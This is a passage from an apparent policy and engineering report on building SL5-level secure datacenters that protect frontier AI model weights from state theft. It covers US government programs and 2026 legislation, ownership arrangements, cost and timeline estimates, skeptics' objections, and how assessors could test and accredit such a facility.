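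A company that uses its best model for its own research has more to lose from theft or sabotage than one that mainly sells access, so its incentive to invest in security may grow as AI research becomes more automated. The underinvestment argument is therefore strongest for the step from SL4 to SL5, which is expensive and mainly protects against harm to others. The argument justifies public money for shared technology, or a rule that binds all developers in a country, but it doesn't show that a government has to own the facilities. Such a rule wouldn't address competition from developers in other countries.

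### Nevo's three stages

In 2025, Nevo proposed a program that would give the United States the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet. Research could continue at full speed while the government and companies developed the technology.

It would begin with a feasibility study by the Defense and Energy departments and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They would examine whether existing government and commercial buildings can be converted, and work out construction requirements, legal powers and how to operate the facility. Conversion is probably more promising for a government site with a guard force than for a commercial datacenter full of equipment, since isolation and shielding are hard to add later.

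Next, the Defense or Energy department would build or fund small pilots that run finished models but don't do pretraining, the first and largest part of training. The pilots would test individual technologies, train staff and process sensitive work for government clients. They would also provide emergency protection for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. A few dozen NVIDIA B200 accelerators could run one copy of a 2-terabyte model for a small number of users, since its weights would fit in the memory of 11. But moving a model into a pilot helps only if the developer also destroys or locks away its other copies.

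If the pilots succeed, the Defense or Energy department would lead construction of full-scale facilities, together with the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, AI developers, chip companies and cloud providers. The government would own the facilities, and public-private partnerships would operate them in a similar way to the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The step from pilots to full-scale facilities is the least developed part of the plan. Nevo doesn't specify what a pilot has to achieve before construction starts. A successful pilot would also leave open the hardest questions about a research laboratory, because it would run only finished models.

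In June, Houchin (2026) proposed a similar program to Congress in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The Defense Department would build and test prototypes of highly secure datacenters, in consultation with the NSA and CAISI. The program would include inference-only clusters or devices that prevent anyone from extracting or changing the model weights, and would produce cost estimates for building or converting full facilities. The department would brief Congress after 180 days and report after a year.

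Houchin, a Republican representative from Indiana, offered the amendment to the annual defense act for 2027, but that guaranteed neither a vote nor adoption. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add provisions to the final bill. Even if the act passes in December 2026 with Houchin's program in it, the report to Congress wouldn't be due until December 2027. If Congress waited for that report before funding a full-scale facility, it would probably miss the SL5 draft's target of 2028 or 2029.

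### Who owns the building

At most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the government owns the land and buildings, and a contractor hires the staff and runs the laboratory. For example, UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Because employees work for the contractor, federal pay scales don't apply to them. A similar arrangement would help with one of Ladish's concerns, that governments can't pay enough to hire the best engineers.

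Private developers have started to put models on national laboratory supercomputers. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. This is evidence that a developer may be willing to place weights in a building it doesn't control, though it doesn't make Venado an SL5 facility.

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to protect their own models. On the current path, AI will probably automate much of AI research before anyone reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. If that forecast is right, a strong argument for this approach is that companies can start building without waiting for Congress.

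A company-owned facility could still operate under government accreditation, with officials approving and inspecting the building. US defense contractors already run SCIFs this way, but they need a government sponsor and classified work to do there. The US government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so it normally can't classify a company's own model weights. A developer that only wants to protect its model therefore has no obvious way to get a SCIF accredited, unless it also does classified work in the building or the government creates a new scheme.

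Large cloud companies already operate classified cloud regions, datacenters isolated from the ordinary cloud and reserved for secret government work. Amazon has run one for Top Secret data since 2014. It now also lets defense contractors run their own classified work on this infrastructure, each in a physically and logically isolated environment. Northrop Grumman is the first contractor to do so, and Amazon is offering customers up to $20 million in credits over three years.

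These regions show that a company can own and operate a datacenter that meets a government's security rules. But the rules mainly protect the government's data. They don't require a hardware cap on outgoing data that would keep terabytes of weights from leaving, or accelerators that withstand physical attacks by a cleared employee.

| | Government-owned, run by a partnership | Company-owned, with government accreditation | Hyperscaler's classified region |
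|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start construction | The government, after the legislature approves the money | The company | The hyperscaler, usually for a government customer |
| Access to restricted technology | Direct | Depends on a contract or new rules | Through government contracts |
| Best suited to | Inference for government, or models too dangerous to leave with a company | A developer's own research laboratory | Government use of commercial models |
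| Main weakness | Slow funding, and the state controls the building | The company may cut corners to save money | Rules written for government data |

If an SIDC serves government analysts, it makes sense for the government to own it, or for it to be a more secure version of a classified region, because the government is the customer. A laboratory that trains frontier models would be harder to move into a government building, because its researchers work on site every day and almost all the software and equipment belongs to the company. Company ownership looks more practical for such a laboratory, with the government contributing clearances, encryptors, intelligence and protection against armed attack.

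### What governments had done by December 2026

In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for high-security AI datacenters for the military and intelligence agencies. The datacenters must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" (quoted in GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*), which closely matches the attackers in RAND's definition of SL5. According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan assigns the technical standards to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, working with industry. NIST's draft analysis followed a year later.

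The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 turned some of these aims into law. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts, and those standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts, according to the national security site Lawfare. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states. The act's provision on datacenters at military bases concerns their energy and usage needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

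Two later bills would go further, but neither would require anyone to build a secure facility. S. 5601, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon how they protect model weights from theft and tampering, update that information every 90 days, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). A House bill introduced in October would have NIST develop voluntary standards against distillation, in which outsiders copy a model's capabilities by collecting its answers (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). A secure building does little to prevent this if the model's owner sells those answers to the public.

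The largest sum is in a budget request for the Defense Department's AI Arsenal, a program for government-owned supercomputers and highly secure datacenters. DefenseScoop reported that the department wants $29.5 billion for it in 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gives $46 billion, but over several years. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that the administration put the $46 billion in a separate package that the Senate could pass by simple majority. House appropriators called the funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated". In mid-November, after Democrats had won both chambers for the next Congress, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that neither the package nor the regular defense budget had a clear path to passage.

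The Action Plan also suggests making federal land available for AI infrastructure, according to GovCIO. In July 2025, the Energy Department selected four of its sites for private AI datacenters and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) mentions plans to build up secure computing at Oak Ridge and at Lawrence Livermore in California for government work on AI threats.

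The Army also wants private datacenters on its bases. Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026) describes a House proposal to allow leases for these datacenters only if the company agrees not to use equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An Army official objected that the rule would drive companies away. It may do so for commercial datacenters, which depend on some Chinese parts. The rule would be less of a burden for the builder of an SL5 facility, who would need to avoid or carefully inspect such parts anyway.

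The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and laboratories with private AI systems. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, said when it joined that the mission aims to speed up scientific discovery and strengthen national security. The mission could give laboratories more practice in running private models, but its main purpose isn't to protect the models' weights.

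In July 2026, CoreWeave (2026) and the defense contractor Leidos announced a plan for an AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited datacenters, where US agencies could train and run models. CoreWeave would supply the accelerators, networking, storage and software. Leidos would help with accreditation, run cyber operations and adapt the service to each agency's work. The companies gave no site, size or opening date, and said deployment depends on federal funding priorities. They promised data protection and "model governance" but didn't mention protecting weights from theft. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) argues that clearance, not chip supply, is the constraint on such projects.

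Amazon's plans are larger. In November 2025, it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and less sensitive government regions.

The best-known comparable projects outside the United States are also classified clouds. In July 2024, Australia announced that Amazon would build a Top Secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. Britain has done more on evaluating models, which can identify those that need strong protection but doesn't protect them. Zelikow and colleagues noted in 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute worked with the security services and may have been ahead of the United States in sensitive testing.

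| Action | Stage | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Secure datacenters in the AI Action Plan | Policy goal | Both government data and weights, if built as described |
| Defense act for 2026, section 1513 | Law | Both, for AI that the Defense Department adopts |
| Defense act for 2026, section 6601 | Law, but only guidance for companies | Weights |
| Houchin's demonstration program | Proposed amendment | Both |
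| S. 5601 | Bill | Weights, through reporting |
| House bill on distillation | Bill | Neither directly; it concerns copying through answers |
| AI Arsenal | Budget request | Mainly government data |
| Energy Department and Army land | Sites selected or on offer | Neither, without further measures |
| Genesis Mission | Under way | Mainly government research data |
| Amazon's classified regions | In operation and expanding | Government data |
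| CoreWeave and Leidos cloud | Planned | Government data |
| Australia's Top Secret cloud | Announced in 2024 | Government data |

Governments are paying for facilities where commercial models can process their classified data, while most measures to protect model weights from theft are guidance or proposals. The two aims overlap, because a model in a SCIF is harder to steal than one in an ordinary datacenter, but the SCIF doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere.

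### Political objections

Some people fear that a government guarding a private model will end up controlling it. US agencies already want more access. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary program for testing models. Access for testing is much less than possession of the weights, but a government that also owned the building that held them would be closer to having both. Developers and governments also don't always agree on how to use a model. In October, The Vanguard USA described a continuing dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Anthropic's model, Claude.

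Splitting the decryption key between the company and the government could reduce this risk, because neither could load the model alone. The government could guard and inspect the building without being able to read the stored weights. This protection weakens once the model is running, because the accelerators then hold readable weights and the government's guards control the doors. A determined government could also change the law or order the company to hand over its part of the key. It could do the same to a company-owned datacenter on its territory, although a seizure is easier when the government owns the datacenter. Splitting the key makes a seizure harder to carry out in secret.

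Ladish also worries that a government could gain a monopoly on one of the most powerful technologies ever. Yet his argument for security favors fewer sites. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Moving all their models into one well-guarded facility might lower that risk considerably, but whoever controlled the facility would have power over every model, and one successful act of sabotage could affect them all.

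A compromise would be one guarded site with separate enclaves, in which each developer keeps its own keys and staff. The developers would share fences, guards and perhaps power, but no single company or agency could use all the models. Outside oversight would still be difficult because much of the site's work would be secret. S. 5601 would require the Secretary of Defense to inform the armed services committees within seven days after a contractor reports an acute risk. This would help legislators find out about security failures, but they would need records of how agencies use the models to find out whether a government was misusing a properly guarded one. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities plan more oversight of AI companies, but a later majority may care less, so the duty to share these records should be in law.

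Smaller developers might object that expensive security rules favor the largest companies. Companies that already have cleared staff and accredited buildings would have a head start. Legislators can limit new duties to the developers whose models most need protection. S. 5601, for example, covers a company only if it has or is seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or uses a model from a company that did. This exempts a small developer that trains its own model, but not a reseller of a large developer's model if its contracts are big enough.

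A publicly owned facility could also rent enclaves to smaller developers, much as national laboratories let outside scientists use their equipment. But each new tenant would bring in more staff and suppliers to vet. Zelikow and colleagues list possible limits on companies' vertical or horizontal integration among the issues for a public-private partnership. A limit on vertical integration could, for instance, stop a hyperscaler that runs the secure site from favoring its own models.

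Allies would want access too. Zelikow and colleagues argue that AI defense should be a coalition effort because the necessary talent, chips and tools come from many countries. They want to limit the core group to governments willing and able to do the work. An ally could send questions to an SIDC in the United States, but its agencies would have to reveal those questions to a foreign-run facility and could lose access during a political dispute. An SIDC on the ally's territory would avoid both problems but would require another copy of the weights. If each site carried an independent 5 percent risk of theft, adding three allied sites to one American site would raise the total risk from 5 to about 19 percent. The partners could instead split the keys and let allied sites run a less capable model whose theft they could tolerate.

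The host state may be the attacker. Its officials can delay permits, search the building, pressure local staff or cut off the power without breaking in. This is another reason to keep the most sensitive weights in the developer's home country. A developer that has to build abroad could keep the key service at home and withhold the keys needed to reload the model if the host became hostile. This arrangement would require a connection or a courier between the key service and the site, and it would not protect the weights if the host seized the accelerators while they were running.

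## Estimating cost, lost performance and time

Few people have estimated the cost of SL5, and their estimates cover different things. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need "tens of billions in funding" but doesn't say how many there would be, how large they would be or how much of the money would go to security. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget, counting everything the company would have to do differently. MIRI estimates that the materials for shielding groups of racks would cost less than 1 percent as much as the accelerators and their equipment, but it doesn't include any other costs. A builder can't derive a budget from any of these estimates but can start from the much better documented price of an ordinary AI datacenter.

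### What an ordinary AI datacenter costs

A typical AI datacenter costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of power supplied to its servers, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing resources behind AI. Servers and other computing equipment account for $30 billion of that, and land, buildings, power and cooling for the other $14 billion.

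Other estimates differ, partly because they assume different chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares figures from NVIDIA and the investment research firm Bernstein. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from the manufacturer Foxconn.

| Estimate by | Cost per GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $35 billion | NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, at $5.9 million per rack including infrastructure |
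| Epoch AI | $44 billion | A typical site, per GW of server power |
| Foxconn | Up to $47 billion | NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin generation, at about $9.1 million per rack |
| NVIDIA | $50–60 billion | The company's own figure, which Bernstein thinks anticipates future chips |

At Epoch AI's price, $20 billion buys about 450 MW with no special security. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nevo's "tens of billions" could therefore be mostly the price of any large AI datacenter, so it is little help in estimating how much more a secure one would cost.

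The largest cloud companies spend far more than this every year. In October 2026, Amazon expected to invest about $220 billion that year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. If security added 30 percent to the cost of a 1 GW site, the extra $13 billion would be less than 2 percent of the four companies' combined spending.

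That comparison makes SL5 look easier to afford than it is, because the companies have already committed most of their cash. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, 70 percent less than a year earlier. The extra $13 billion would take about a fifth of it. The companies could borrow more or cancel other projects, but they would give up capacity that earns revenue.

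### A simple cost model

Suppose an ordinary facility costs C and delivers Q units of useful computing. A secure one costs C(1 + p), where p is the premium for construction and equipment, and delivers Q(1 − d), where d is the share of computing lost to security measures. Dividing cost by output for each facility, and then one result by the other, gives

relative cost per unit of useful computing = (1 + p) / (1 − d)

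With p = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the result is 1.44, so each unit of computing costs 44 percent more. This is higher than the 40 percent sum of the two numbers because the owner also pays the premium on the extra machines needed to make up for the lost output.

These inputs are illustrative, but the tests on Blackwell GPUs support a d of 0.02 to 0.04 for well-configured inference and at least 0.10 to 0.13 for training. There is no comparable source for p, though a builder can narrow it down from a breakdown of capital costs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites two breakdowns in which computing equipment makes up about 70 and 80 percent of a datacenter's capital cost. Everything else is 20 to 30 percent, so a p of 0.3 means that land, buildings, power and cooling cost twice as much as usual while the chips cost the same. That seems a cautious assumption for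 a large site, since shielding and alarms don't require twice as many transformers or chillers. Buying a tenth more servers, so that failed ones can wait for a quarterly repair visit, adds another 0.07 or 0.08 to p.

The yearly premium is somewhat lower, because buildings last longer than chips. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW datacenter costs a hyperscaler $8.5 billion a year, including electricity and staff. In its model, each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, and each dollar spent on the building adds 13 cents. Doubling the $14 billion spent on everything except computing equipment would therefore add about $1.8 billion a year. If output also fell by 10 percent, useful computing would cost about 35 percent more, or roughly $3 billion more a year for a gigawatt. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of Epoch AI figures that don't match exactly.

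### Small facilities and new chips

The premium also depends on the site's size, because some security costs stay much the same regardless of how many servers it holds. The owner has to verify the data cap, set up a vetting program and hire guards even for a single rack. Suppose these fixed costs come to $200 million (again an illustrative figure). They would add about 0.5 percent to the price of a 1 GW site and 4.5 percent to that of a 100 MW site. For a single Blackwell rack at Bernstein's price, they would be 34 times the price of the rack and its infrastructure. A pilot will therefore look very expensive per unit of computing, and its sponsor should judge it by its total cost, which is small compared with that of a full-scale site.

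Chip development is another fixed cost. If designing a secure accelerator costs $1 billion, a customer who orders 100,000 chips pays $10,000 per chip for development, and one who orders 10,000 pays $100,000. The $1 billion is assumed, and the real figure depends on how much of an existing design the manufacturer can reuse.

Foxconn's 1 GW datacenter holds up to 3,557 racks of 72 accelerators, or about 256,000 accelerators, each with a $184,000 share of the facility's total cost. A development charge of $10,000 per accelerator would add about 5 percent to this, and a $100,000 charge about 54 percent. An order of 10,000 chips would fill a site of about 39 MW, which is large for an SIDC. Developing a new chip for one such facility would be a poor investment, but the charge would add little to the cost if several governments and hyperscalers ordered together. This is one of the better arguments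 for developing the hardware jointly.

A specially developed chip might also reach the market a generation late. A Blackwell rack performs 1.44 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second) of inference and a Rubin rack 3.6, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The Rubin rack is 2.5 times as fast, but it also costs more and draws more power, which reduces the penalty for using the older chip. The same amount of computing would cost only about 12 percent more on Blackwell, using Bernstein's and Foxconn's prices, but would need about 50 percent more electrical capacity. At a site with a fixed power supply, the extra power would matter more than the extra cost.

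The table below combines these parts. It leaves out fixed costs other than chip development and assumes a new chip is neither late nor slower than a commercial one.

| Facility | p | d | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.44 |
| Large SIDC with commercial chips, 50 percent higher building costs and a tenth more servers | 0.22 | 0.03 | 1.26 |
| Research laboratory with commercial chips and doubled building costs | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.48 |
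| The same laboratory with 100,000 newly developed chips | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.53 |
| The same SIDC with 10,000 newly developed chips | 0.76 | 0.03 | 1.81 |

Ladish's guess implies a similar ratio for a laboratory. If security takes a third of the budget, everything else takes two thirds, so the total is 1.5 times what it would be without SL5. This is weak confirmation, because the laboratory's p rests on an assumption and Ladish didn't consider his guess well calibrated.

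### Costs outside the formula

Slower research may cost a laboratory more than all its shielding. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Suppose a laboratory makes such progress on its own, and waiting for code tests and escorts slows it by 20 percent. After one year, it would need about 25 percent more computing to reach the performance it would have had without the delays, and after two years about 55 percent more. The loss would be smaller to the extent that the laboratory can adopt ideas published by others, but even half the effect would rival the cost of the building after a few years.

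Users of an SIDC don't do research there, but they may have to wait for better models. If the operator needs three months to verify and install each new model, and developers release one every six months, users spend half their time on an outdated model. If the operator skipped every other release to save on verification, users would fall further behind.

Delays in construction also cost money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modeled a 100 MW commercial site worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would reduce that value by $543 million, more than doubling the price of electricity would. Lost output can cost even more. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent. If losing revenue lowers the value at the same rate, a permanent 3 percent slowdown costs about as much as a one-year delay,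 and a 10 percent slowdown costs three times as much. A company that sells computing might therefore do well to wait for faster secure chips. A developer in a close race probably wouldn't, because it could lose the lead during a year's delay.

Idle time can cost more than anything else. Epoch AI assumes that a datacenter runs at 71 percent of capacity. If government analysts used an SIDC only during a 40-hour week, it would run at no more than 24 percent, and each unit of computing would cost about three times as much, before any security premium. Comer and Young's decision to let users wait helps reduce idle time, because analysts could leave long jobs to run overnight.

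This problem is harder for a company that wants only the option of SL5. A finished 1 GW site would still cost nearly $8 billion a year if it sat idle, because electricity accounts for only about $600 million of the annual bill on Epoch AI's assumptions. The owner could use the site for ordinary work until SL5 was needed. But the machines would then have run outside code and been accessible to a larger staff for years, so the owner would have to inspect or replace many of them before trusting them with the weights.

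Suitable workers are also scarce. Quartz (2026) cites an estimate that the American construction industry was short of about 439,000 workers in November 2025. It also reports that datacenter construction pays up to 30 percent more than other building work, and that one company expected to need 4,000 to 5,000 workers on a single site. Vetting further reduces the number of workers available. Higher wages would add little to the total cost, since labor is only part of the 20 to 30 percent that isn't spent on computing equipment, but the lack of a crew of cleared electricians could delay the whole site.

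### When a facility could open

RAND writes that owners can build SIDCs "today using proven technologies", meaning that they could start now. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, the date by which the slow work should be finished. The two timelines are therefore closer than they seem.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary US AI datacenter, from approval to first operation | About 24 months |
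| Increase to full capacity at a 100 MW site | About another year |
| Delivery of a large transformer in North America | More than 2 years on average, up to 5 |
| First GPU with confidential computing, from customer request to product | About 4 years |
| RAND's SL3 measures | 6 to 12 months |
| Nevo's government program | 2 to 3 years |
| Activation of SL5 in the Task Force's plan | Up to 6 months |

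The first three figures come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Their 24-month figure excludes choosing the site and obtaining most permits. At that pace, a large SIDC approved in January 2027 would open in January 2029, about when the Task Force wants its option. Some projects move faster. OpenAI, for example, started up the first 147 MW at Abilene in 13 months. Others run late. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity behind schedule. A small SIDC could open sooner than any of these if it needed only a few racks and a government had a guarded building to spare.

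The rest of the gap exists mostly because the facilities have different requirements. An SIDC can probably use commercial GPUs, but a laboratory needs isolation features that chip companies may not deliver before 2030. The Task Force's date is therefore realistic for the building but optimistic for the chips, unless a firmware change can provide those features.

Scope is only part of the explanation, because nobody has yet shown that RAND's proven components work together. In 2025, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could "both fully utilize and defend" frontier AI against such attackers. RAND's design is a plan for defending a model, but its users accept delays and a narrow range of tasks, so it doesn't refute Nevo's point about full use.

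Thiergart and colleagues start with the slowest measures because activation in six months is possible only if almost everything expensive already exists. In those last six months, a company could move the weights, disconnect the network and reassign staff it had already vetted, but it wouldn't have time to build a shielded hall or wait for a new chip. It would also need to have most of the measures for lower security levels in place. In December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, both companies have two levels to climb to reach SL5, and the six months can cover only the last part.

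Models keep growing, and the record for computing capacity in a single datacenter has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If this continues, a site that would match the record when it is approved will have about one eleventh of the record capacity when it opens 24 months later. This is acceptable for an SIDC, which only has to be big enough to run the model. A laboratory that wants to train the next frontier model has to plan for a much larger site than today's models require, or add halls later while the first one is running. In 2024, RAND warned that rapid progress in AI would call for investments in security "starting today", and more than two years have passed since then.

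### Could SL5 stop a top-priority attack?

This spending makes no sense if a state can steal the weights anyway. Skeptics doubt that anyone could protect a file in daily use against a top-priority state operation for even two years, and some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 also thought that no system would seriously hinder such an operation. Skeptics add that organizations ask for very high assurance but rarely accept the strictest measures, because they find the isolation or the supply-chain rules unbearable. The organizations then adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent.

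The first point is hard to refute without a facility to test, but the defense doesn't have to be perfect to be worth its price. In the earlier example, a theft costs the company $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion. At those losses, a $13 billion premium on a 1 GW laboratory pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by about 22 percentage points over the facility's life. An SIDC that costs an extra $300 million has to lower it by only half a percentage point, provided there isn't a copy elsewhere that is easier to steal. So a skeptic who thinks SL5 would stop one attack in ten should reject the laboratory but might still accept the SIDC.

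SL5's benefits should be measured against SL4's, because SL4 would stop many of the same attacks at lower cost. The evidence is weakest for this comparison. A government might pay more than a company would for the same protection, since it also counts the harm an attack would do to people outside the company.

The skeptics' second point is valid for laboratories, where isolation interferes with research and with selling the model. It is weaker for government inference, because agencies already work in isolated classified clouds. In both cases, an owner who gradually weakens the rules pays for SL5 but gets SL3 or SL4, so the budget has to include outsiders with the authority to report when the rules are weakened.

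Owners should budget for replacing encryptors during the life of the building, because current encryption may become less secure. Daily Sabah reported that the NSA considers unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement by the agency and other US officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. If encryption did weaken, encrypted drives, links between sites and stored copies of the weights would all be less safe. A hardware cap would still work, since it limits the amount of data and doesn't rely on encryption.

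### Are the weights worth this much protection?

Another objection is that competitors soon publish the weights of models that are nearly as good. If an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after each guarded one, a thief gains a lead of six months at most. At $3 billion a year for a gigawatt, protecting each lead would cost about $1.5 billion, far more than most would be worth to an agency that just wants good answers.

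But six months could matter a lot to a company whose models do its research, because its lead might grow during that time. Open-weight models also match only the models that competitors know about, and a developer may keep its best model for internal use, so the public may never see how far ahead it is. An equivalent model can't replace the stolen one for every purpose. A spy who has the weights of the model that a government relies on can search at leisure for inputs that make that model fail. An SIDC also keeps analysts' questions secret, which remains useful even when similar models are freely available.

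If the objection is right, protection also costs less. If the weights lose their value after one year, the owner can allow about 2,000 tokens a second of outgoing data, instead of the 400 allowed under the five-year cap, and could also accept less shielding. Before choosing the limits, an owner should therefore estimate how long a model will stay ahead, and recheck the estimate with each new model.

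Stolen ideas are a more serious problem for a laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a one-year lead in techniques is worth as much as tripling a rival's computing power. Techniques are also easier to steal. The study lists 44 ways to obtain them, and its participants considered spying through people highly feasible even for the least capable class of attacker. At the two highest levels of protection, developers would have to restrict their researchers' travel and communication, which would probably disrupt daily work more than guarding the weights does.

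Weight security still matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as a precondition for protecting ideas, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. They also note that a company can reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and the equivalent of SL2 for its ideas. The choice depends largely on what the rival lacks. A developer who fears a state with enough chips and engineers to use stolen techniques should spend part of the enclave budget on limiting what each researcher knows.

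## Testing and accrediting the finished facility

Before loading the real weights, the owner of an SL5 facility needs evidence that the facility will keep them safe. At lower levels, an auditor can mostly check that the required measures are in place, such as the 262 controls on RAND's list for SL3. But RAND defines SL5 by whether a facility can withstand a top-priority state operation, so a facility could have every measure on a checklist and still fail to meet SL5.

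### Why passing every check isn't enough

An OC5 attacker has expertise years ahead of public research, so testers can't try all of its methods. Theft may also leave no trace, because a spy who copies the weights leaves the originals where they were. Suppose an owner estimates a 20 percent chance of theft in a given year and expects to notice 30 percent of thefts. If the year passes without an alarm, the chance that someone stole the weights anyway is

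(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.15

A quiet year therefore lowers the estimate only from 20 to 15 percent.

Failed attacks by testers are better evidence, but showing that a facility is secure takes many of them. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 failed attempts, and the result would apply only to attackers no better than the testers.

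The owner therefore has to use several kinds of evidence to argue that the facility meets SL5. The assessor can ask for what safety engineers call an assurance case, in which the owner writes down the main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Unlike a checklist, an assurance case shows readers which claims have little support.

### Evidence an assessor can demand

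| Evidence | What the assessor can do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Compare every cable, door and one-way line in the building with the plans | A connection that is hidden and on no plan |
| Proofs | Read the theorems and assumptions, and rerun the proof checker | A channel that the theorem leaves out, or a device that differs from the design |
| Attestation logs | Match the devices that reported with the inventory | A stolen key that produces valid reports |
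| Exfiltration tests | Try to send out dummy weights | A route the testers didn't think of |
| Emission measurements | Transmit inside the shield and listen outside | Signals too weak for the receiver |
| Hardware inspection | X-ray devices and take a sample apart | A tiny change, or an altered chip outside the sample |
| Government exercises | Attack with insider credentials and unpublished flaws | Methods that only the rival state has |

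For attestation, Thiergart and colleagues require continuous checks and a log that reveals tampering. Engineers can build such a log by including in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator could still rewrite the entire chain undetected unless an outsider holds a recent fingerprint. The owner could send the assessor a 256-bit fingerprint every day, which would fit under even a tight cap on outgoing data. The assessor could later read the full log on site and check it against those fingerprints.

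Emission measurements are easy to misread. Confirming 100 dB of shielding requires a receiver that can detect a signal ten billion times weaker than the one sent. If the receiver can detect signals no more than 80 dB weaker and picks up nothing, the test shows only that the shield provides at least 80 dB. The test report should therefore state the weakest signal the equipment could have detected.

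No agreed method exists for some of this evidence. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and guides. They found no detailed standard for testing security by trying to steal the weights, whether people or software make the attempt, or for requiring four independent security layers. Existing standards also don't cover limits on outgoing data. Two competent assessors could therefore test the same enclave in different ways and reach different conclusions.

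### Exercises by government teams

Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The teams would use zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering, and would test with insider credentials to find out what a disloyal employee could do. The owner would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

Insider credentials matter because a team that starts outside and fails at the first of eight security layers learns nothing about the other seven. The assessor could instead let the team start behind each layer in turn. This would also show whether the same method defeats more than one layer.

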